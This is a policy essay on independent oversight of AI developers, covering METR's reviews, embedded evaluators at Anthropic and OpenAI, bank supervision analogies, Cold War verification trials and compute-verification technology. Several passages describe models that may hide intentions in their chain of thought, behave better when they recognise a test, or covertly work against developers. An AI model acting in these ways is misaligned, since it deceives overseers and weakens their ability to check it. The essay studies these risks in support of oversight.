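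The most useful part of the review was probably a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered, in what looks like an honest mistake, that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

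The review offered much less protection against deliberate deception. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed, advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack, and let METR contact them and other staff privately. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement under which Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, but METR had only an informal understanding that the company would use the review to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions.

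METR (2026) used the same four criteria for redactions when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. In particular, it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence came partly from evidence that anyone could see.

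METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about the danger of a model automating AI research, and Anthropic prepared changes (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had relied partly on evidence that it did not include in the report, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. This points to a limit on policing redactions, since a company can leave secret information out of a report and have nothing to redact.

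### From a pledge to a contract

In all these reviews, METR started from an argument that Anthropic had chosen to write. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to a broader arrangement in which embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He wanted governments to require the same of other companies but did not make Anthropic's commitment conditional on that. Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI the same day.

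On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. This appears to conflict with *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), which says that evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially.

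Publication was the most contentious issue. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

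Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the training details a competitor would most like to know can also be the ones that show whether a model is dangerous. Nobody can settle every such case in advance. It matters more who decides when a dispute arises and whether readers learn of it.

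More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter demanding that outside evaluators have control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that on 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also argued that month that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

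The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced the next day met many of these demands. CNA reported that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices.

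Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the missing text. METR has also said its report will describe the limits on its access. A rival would therefore know when to be suspicious, even without seeing the redacted text.

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The embedded team works under binding agreements and keeps its findings from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

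Withholding the architecture could matter for safety. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. Such a model might reason about complex matters without leaving a readable trace. Evaluators who cannot see the architecture may have to take the company's word that its model does not work this way. This matters more as evaluators rely on chains of thought to spot misbehaviour.

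Most other evaluators at Anthropic will have fewer rights than METR. The company is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One closely defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Intermediate | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly |
| Employee-like | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Similar to the intermediate level |

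SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrow access to review the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Starting small with a new partner is sensible, but a review that needs the company's approval does little to convince a rival, however expert the reviewer. When UA.News published *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR was the only organisation with the highest level of access.

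### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI says the assessors can use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models. Each assessor has its own terms, which thezvi sets out in detail.

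| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | People OpenAI selects | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One run, with a separate assessment of monitoring under discussion | No terms announced | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
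| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Pre-approved researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | No period announced | No terms announced | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

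Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows that small clauses can matter a lot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. METR has a fairly similar agreement with Anthropic.

The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from any employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but an employee with bad news would have to accept that management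 would probably hear about the conversation.

Such an employee might be especially cautious because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the July breach. He said OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The other two also saw the agreements as a retreat.

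Critics outside the company agreed with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said these conversations matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

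OpenAI's main defence is that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. It says it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally.

These are fair reasons for a pilot to start small, but the access is still not employee-like. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still gave METR roughly the access of its own risk staff. The assessments also have a narrower purpose than the one Amodei set out. As thezvi notes, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A rival deciding whether to trust a promise of restraint would probably care more about that than about anything on the list.

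In late September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that set a more modest standard than Altman's pledge. It included independent evaluation but left open how it should work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported OpenAI's claim that its new programme supported its commitments under the accord, which seems plausible. OpenAI's agreements with the assessors may well produce valuable findings. But California sued OpenAI over safety at around the same time, and a company under that much pressure might invite assessors in whether or not it was trustworthy, so the invitation alone is weak evidence that OpenAI is trustworthy.

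Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord too. Google and Meta had already accepted some outside scrutiny by joining Anthropic and OpenAI in a four-week pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions unless it said otherwise. These are good terms for publication, but evaluators have less chance to see how a company behaves near deadlines during a short assessment than they would with a continuing presence.

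### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators keep people on site who can spot dangerous bets early.

There is reasonable evidence that supervision makes banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve. They used the fact that supervisors devote more hours to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank of a given size gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans and had less volatile earnings, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

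Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied the effects of weakened supervision. In 1983 the federal agency overseeing savings and loan associations moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff did not move with it. Lenders in the district then took more risks than comparable lenders elsewhere. Both studies concern supervision in general, so they cannot show how much of the effect depends on having examiners on site.

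Resident examiners have also missed or tolerated serious problems. About 65 examiners from one federal regulator were working on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when a trading portfolio lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the portfolio out of its regular reports to the regulator. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors did see many of the problems, and 31 of their findings were still unresolved when the bank failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough to get the problems fixed.

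These failures make a team of six look small. In Global Security Mag, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. METR may struggle to supply them. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but Barnes has said it cannot find enough researchers to hire. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the July breach at OpenAI, they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

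Bank supervisors also have more power than METR. They act under laws that a bank cannot cancel, and they can order it to change its conduct, whereas METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are socially too close to the company to meet the standards for financial auditors. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

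SE Gyges is right that METR could not restrain Anthropic the way a regulator can restrain a bank. But METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over a bank examiner in building confidence. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, so a rival bank learns little from them. METR has continued to publish since the new arrangement began, including a November review of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research.

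The right to publish is less useful if evaluators are afraid to use it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The investigation at OpenAI is an example. OpenAI first offered two days on site and extended this to six over three visits, but the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

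An evaluator hired by invitation will always face some of this pressure, even if nobody makes a threat. Long contracts would help, and so would funding from a common pool and a rule that a company must publicly explain why it ended an evaluator's access. Anthropic would already damage its reputation if it expelled METR after an unwelcome report, but it could avoid that damage by quietly choosing a more lenient evaluator when the current arrangement ends.

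### Claims an evaluator can and cannot check

Embedded evaluators are best placed to check claims about what a developer has done. With access to records and staff, they can confirm that the developer ran the tests it reported, got the results it published and followed its safety framework (the policy that links dangerous capabilities to promised safeguards). They can also compare the developer's account of an incident with the logs and ask the people involved what happened. How much a rival should trust the evaluators' findings depends on whether the logs are complete and the people can speak freely.

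Outside evaluators could also reveal progress a company has kept in-house. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can break down if too much time passes between building an AI model and revealing it. An evaluator who sees unreleased models and is allowed to describe them publicly could shorten that delay. Transluce could not do this at OpenAI under its current terms, which bar it from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company.

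A claim to have paused is harder to confirm. Evaluators can see that a particular training run has stopped, and engineers may tell them if work has moved elsewhere. But evaluators cannot rule out another run on machines they do not know about, so even an honest developer cannot use this kind of access to prove that no such run exists. Six evaluators at one company's offices could easily miss one, especially if only a few trusted employees were involved.

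Evaluators also cannot certify that a model is safe, because the science is not good enough. METR had doubts about Opus 4.6 because the model may have known when it was being tested, and full access to the company's files would not have removed those doubts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the breach at OpenAI, said afterwards that there were no good approaches for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. An evaluator can usefully report that a developer looked carefully for problems and found none, but the model may still have problems that the developer missed.

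All of this assumes the audience trusts the evaluator. An American rival might accept METR's findings, particularly if METR also works inside the rival's offices. A Chinese developer or ministry has much less reason to rely on an American nonprofit selected by an American company, and it cannot send its own people to check. To reassure that audience, an American developer would need evaluators both sides accept, or a way to prove what its computers are doing without requiring trust in anyone on site.

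## Trying out verification technology before a treaty requires it

Embedded evaluators can reassure only those rivals who trust them. Engineers are developing tools that would let rivals check some claims about AI computing without trusting each other, but most aren't ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

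Companies can start developing and testing verification tools before governments agree on anything. If the tools take five years to develop and governments strike a deal three years from now, starting today would let checks begin two years after the deal instead of five. The deal may not last five years. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, for example, lasted only about 18 months. A company that hosts early trials gives governments the option to use the tools later without committing them to do so.

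A company that hosts a trial of verification technology leaves behind tested designs and people who know how to run the equipment, even if it only wants publicity and rivals doubt its intentions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) argues for "radical optionality", meaning that several teams should build systems to verify different claims instead of relying on one plan. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds such systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound.

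But the option is worth little if no government wants to use it. Sceptics may also keep objecting after a trial has resolved their technical doubts. Two private experiments from the end of the Cold War show both the promise of early trials and these limits.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing did not ban underground tests because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States demanded. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told an American colleague that the Soviet Union would now let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall strong opposition to the idea in the Politburo in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American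 environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. The NRDC's seismologists had the first of three stations running by 9 July.

The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the instruments recorded background noise and natural tremors. The researchers wanted to measure ground noise, which limits how small an explosion a station can detect, and how much the local rock weakens seismic waves. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reported a clear recording of a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away.

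The effect of the rock mattered because the United States was claiming that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula based mostly on tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so the formula overstates the size of explosions where the rock is cooler. For an American test in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons, when the announced size was 80 (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). With the best available correction for Kazakhstan, the estimates for all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was respecting the limit.

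In 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons next to the Soviet test site to show how sensitive the stations were. The smaller blast was 15,000 times weaker than the treaty limit. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), they invited three members of Congress and reporters to watch. The team set up matching stations around the Nevada test site in 1988. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million, which private foundations largely covered.

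Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who conceived the project, didn't think the stations were scientifically essential. He told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect small explosions. The project was meant to convince people who doubted this, and it seems to have worked in Congress. Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording on the House floor on 8 August 1986, the day the House voted against most American tests. NRDC said several moderates, including Les Aspin, had seen the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing.

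The Reagan administration was much harder to persuade. It would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device the administration preferred. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle to a test ban, because several administrations wanted to keep testing and used technical uncertainty as an excuse. This is a striking concession from Paine, whose employer, NRDC, had spent millions on showing that verification was possible.

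Von Hippel and colleagues, several of whom took part in these efforts, link the stations to the 1992 law in which Congress ordered an end to American tests by late 1996 if other countries stopped too, and then to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Soviet collapse and the closure of the Kazakh test site must also have contributed a lot. The stations probably weakened one argument against a ban, which helped once enough politicians wanted one.

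### A warhead off Yalta, 1989

Velikhov and Cochran next tried to show that inspectors could tell whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. Sea-launched cruise missiles had become a sticking point in arms talks because the nuclear and conventional versions often look the same. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed at their 1987 summit to run joint experiments on the problem. According to Cochran, the United States then did nothing about it and opposed the private experiment.

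On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested seven types of detector on the Soviet cruiser Slava, which carried one nuclear-armed missile for the test. The American team placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Such detectors measure the energy of gamma rays precisely enough to identify the material emitting them. A KGB officer watched the team to enforce a 10-minute limit, but Cochran and a colleague added "setup and calibration" periods and recorded for about 24 minutes.

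*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that a detector counted 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck. The detector picked up uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, and the paper estimates that it could have identified them from about 4 metres away. A Soviet neutron detector found the warhead from a helicopter about 70 metres away.

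Two of the Soviet detectors failed. One, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel, and the other, on shore, was too far away. The scientists also agreed that a shielded warhead, or one stored near a reactor, would be extremely hard to find. These failures were useful because Soviet academicians had been arguing about the range of such detectors, and one had claimed that they worked from kilometres away.

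The experiment's effect on policy is hard to see. Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies could store their tactical warheads on shore. Powell replied in December 1989 that this didn't suit naval operations, that reloading the weapons in a crisis could send an alarming signal, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify such a deal. Less than two years later, President Bush took the weapons off surface ships anyway, without joint verification. So the lack of verification had not been decisive, and the experiment did not provide anything Bush was waiting for.

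The American recording gave later researchers a gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead, which was still the only unclassified one when Cochran gave his account in 2011. He thought the bigger lesson was that policymakers who ignore reports pay attention when scientists demonstrate something in front of reporters and legislators.

### What one developer could host now

An AI developer could begin with attestation, which is hardware-based cryptographic proof that a particular program ran on a particular machine. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.

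When the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number the outside party has just supplied, so the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one. The outside party compares the hashes with those of software it has already inspected, and sends its data only if they match. The chip also encrypts everything in its memory, so the operator can't read the data. The outside party still has to trust the chip's manufacturer to guard its keys and not collude with the operator.

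Attestation covers only the machines that produce it. To check a whole cluster of AI chips, a developer could let a verifier record hashes of everything that goes in and out, and later re-run a sample of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do the recording. A full check would go roughly like this:

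1. Technicians fit taps to every data cable between the cluster and the outside world.
2. The taps hash the traffic. The verifier keeps the hashes, which do not disclose the contents.
3. The developer stores the underlying data and logs what each job was.
4. The verifier later picks some jobs at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. In a sealed facility that both sides monitor, the verifier confirms that the data match the earlier hashes, re-runs the jobs and compares the results.
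6. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

The hashes stop the developer from substituting innocent data after it learns which jobs the verifier has picked. Comparing the results is difficult because AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the rounding errors depend on the order of addition, so an honest re-run may give slightly different results. The verifier has to allow for small differences, and a cheater could hide messages in them. Training is also harder to re-run than a chatbot's answers, because thousands of chips may work on one job for weeks.

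Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its upfront price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Monitoring traffic between chips inside the building is harder because there is much more of it.

A developer could also declare how much computing power it has and let inspectors check, which needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The developer would then keep a register of what the chips did, and the verifier would check parts of it.

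For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm what the chips were doing for 70 million of those hours, 2 million remain unexplained. A banned training run that needs 20 million chip-hours could not have happened on those chips in that month. A developer could still spread the run over ten months, so the verifier would have to keep a running total of unexplained hours.

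### Trials in 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial of attestation between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined worked with them to run a test on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher could write the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the machine received the real files over an encrypted channel. It shut down after delivering the result.

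The "real" files were themselves stand-ins. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. The trial was therefore a better test of the approval process than of the security.

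Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says that developers and oversight bodies could apply this approach at scale today. That may be true of the basic method, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) acknowledges that the pilot had not reached the main goal of having two organisations protect things they actually wanted to keep secret.

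Google DeepMind came closer in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without seeing its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or showing Google their questions. The research institute AVERI tested the model with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content.

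This was an advance because each side had something to lose. But Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators could not inspect all the code, since rewriting Google's private software would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to check its hash. Google owned the model and the cloud and also ran the service that verified the attestation, so an evaluator who seriously distrusted Google would have wanted someone else to do the verifying. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement.

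The Google trial also ran on a single H100, while the largest models need many chips working together. It kept a test secret, which is a different task from proving that a company has not trained a banned model. Amodo is building a pilot for that second task, using network taps and re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

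### What a random sample can catch

Re-running every job would roughly double a developer's computing bill, so a verifier would re-run only a sample. Suppose it picks 2 per cent of jobs at random and a violation needs 100 jobs. Each of those jobs has a 98 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. The verifier therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one.

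| Share of jobs re-run | Violation needs 10 jobs | 100 jobs | 300 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The total number of jobs doesn't affect the chance of detection, which helps anyone monitoring a very large data centre. But the table assumes that the verifier recognises every forbidden job it re-runs. If it recognises only half of them, a 2 per cent sample works no better than a 1 per cent sample with perfect recognition, and the chance of detection for 100 forbidden jobs falls from 87 to 63 per cent. Even with perfect recognition, a developer could cut the chance to 18 per cent by packing its violation into 10 very large jobs. The verifier could counter this by sampling jobs that use more computing power at a higher rate.

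The method can't detect jobs run at undeclared data centres. If a developer runs all 100 forbidden jobs at a site that the verifier doesn't know about, none of them can enter the sample, so the chance of detection is zero even if the verifier re-runs every declared job.

A clean result should reassure a rival less if the developer could be cheating at a hidden site. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer is cheating. If cheating could happen only at declared sites, a clean 2 per cent sample would lower that estimate to about 5 per cent. If the rival thinks that half of all cheating developers would use a hidden site, a cheating developer has a 57 per cent chance of producing a clean sample, and the rival's estimate falls only to about 20 per cent. A bigger sample hardly helps, since even re-running all the work at declared sites would leave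 the estimate at about 18 per cent.

Better evidence about where the chips are would help much more. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to spot. They worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too. A single firm that volunteers could let an inspector compare its chip purchases with its suppliers' records. But it might still rent chips through another company, and it cannot give inspectors access to its competitors' buildings. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to detect some of what these checks miss.

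### A host who intends to cheat

Trials at a friendly company can measure how much the equipment slows down work, how often it raises false alarms and how long the legal work takes. They can't measure how often the equipment would detect cheating, because the host isn't trying to cheat. The Soviet Navy told the scientists on the Slava which tube held the warhead and left the warhead unshielded. Similarly, the 2024 pilot used GPT-2, which nobody involved had any reason to steal.

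Paying someone to attack a verification system can expose its weaknesses before a treaty depends on it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* (2026) describes an 18-month project to do this on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a startup, builds the monitoring equipment, which is meant to verify where the chips are, what work they do and which model they run. The institute controls the attacks and doesn't show Lucid its plan in advance. Its team will try to forge attestations, fake the power readings, send data out by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if the system fails.

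This is a much better test than a friendly demonstration, but it falls short of what a treaty would need. Lucid admits that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that its equipment can't detect undeclared computers. A hired team also has less time and money than a government. Harack warns that today's confidential computing, which the OpenMined and Google trials used, was designed for commercial customers. It may be good enough for ordinary commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

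Estimates of how long a stronger system would take vary by component. Most of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research, but one of the most encouraging is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, monitors its work and resists tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues say that one workable scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse secret data. They expect this to be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but think detailed rules for AI weapons would still be very hard to verify.

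Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than time, at least for the parts with published estimates. Attested computing slows an H100 by less than 5 per cent, and the outside taps would cost a negligible share of a data centre's budget. The slow work is making the equipment secure enough to withstand an attack. Lucid cites a review by Amodo that found good progress on the underlying algorithms but rated physical security, the installation of taps and the security of the re-running servers as not on track. According to the review, nobody had yet begun to test a re-running system by attacking it.

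A frontier developer could help most by lending a working cluster for such attacks. Its engineers know how real training jobs behave and where someone could hide one, and a small research institute would struggle to reproduce that knowledge. The five-year estimate assumes a serious effort, and a 16-chip testbed still falls far short of that.

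## How one company's practice reaches its rivals and the law

A developer that lends out a cluster for testing or lets METR into its offices can influence its rivals even if they distrust its motives. Recruits, customers and reporters may ask the other developers why they haven't done the same, and lawmakers may copy the practice into a bill. Either response gives rivals more to lose by refusing. This matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where rivals would refuse even if they trusted the developer, unless refusing carried a large enough penalty.

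### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that voluntary disclosure should spread without a law requiring it. They considered a seller that knows how good its product is and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers who understand this will assume the worst about a silent seller. Economists call the process unravelling because the sellers with the best products disclose first, then the next best, and so on.

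Suppose an expert would score the safety practices of five AI developers at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The public can't see a developer's score unless the developer discloses it, so it gives every silent developer the average score of the silent group. Each developer wants the highest rating it can get, and disclosure is free.

| Developers still silent | Rating of a silent developer | Who speaks next, and what it gains |
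|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The 90 gains 40 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | The 70 gains 30 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The 50 gains 20 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The 30 gains 10 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The worst developer gains nothing by speaking, but its silence now identifies it.

Now suppose that disclosure loses a developer the equivalent of 25 points in staff time, legal risk and lost secrets. The best developer still discloses, because 90 − 25 = 65 is better than the 50 it would get by staying silent. The second then gets 45 by disclosing and 40 by staying silent, so it discloses too. The third would get 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. The public can't tell which of these three are mediocre and which are reckless.

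With the same numbers, it is also stable for three developers to disclose. If the public already expects the middle developer to disclose, it rates silent developers at 20, the average of 30 and 10, so the middle developer prefers the 25 it gets by disclosing. A temporary push, such as a summit where companies promise to publish, could therefore lead a developer to disclose when it would not have done so by itself, and the new expectation could keep it disclosing.

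Unravelling also depends on the public knowing that a company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is less damning if the company may have no information. In AI, this creates a bad incentive not to test, since a developer that never checks whether its model helps people make bioweapons has no result to hide.

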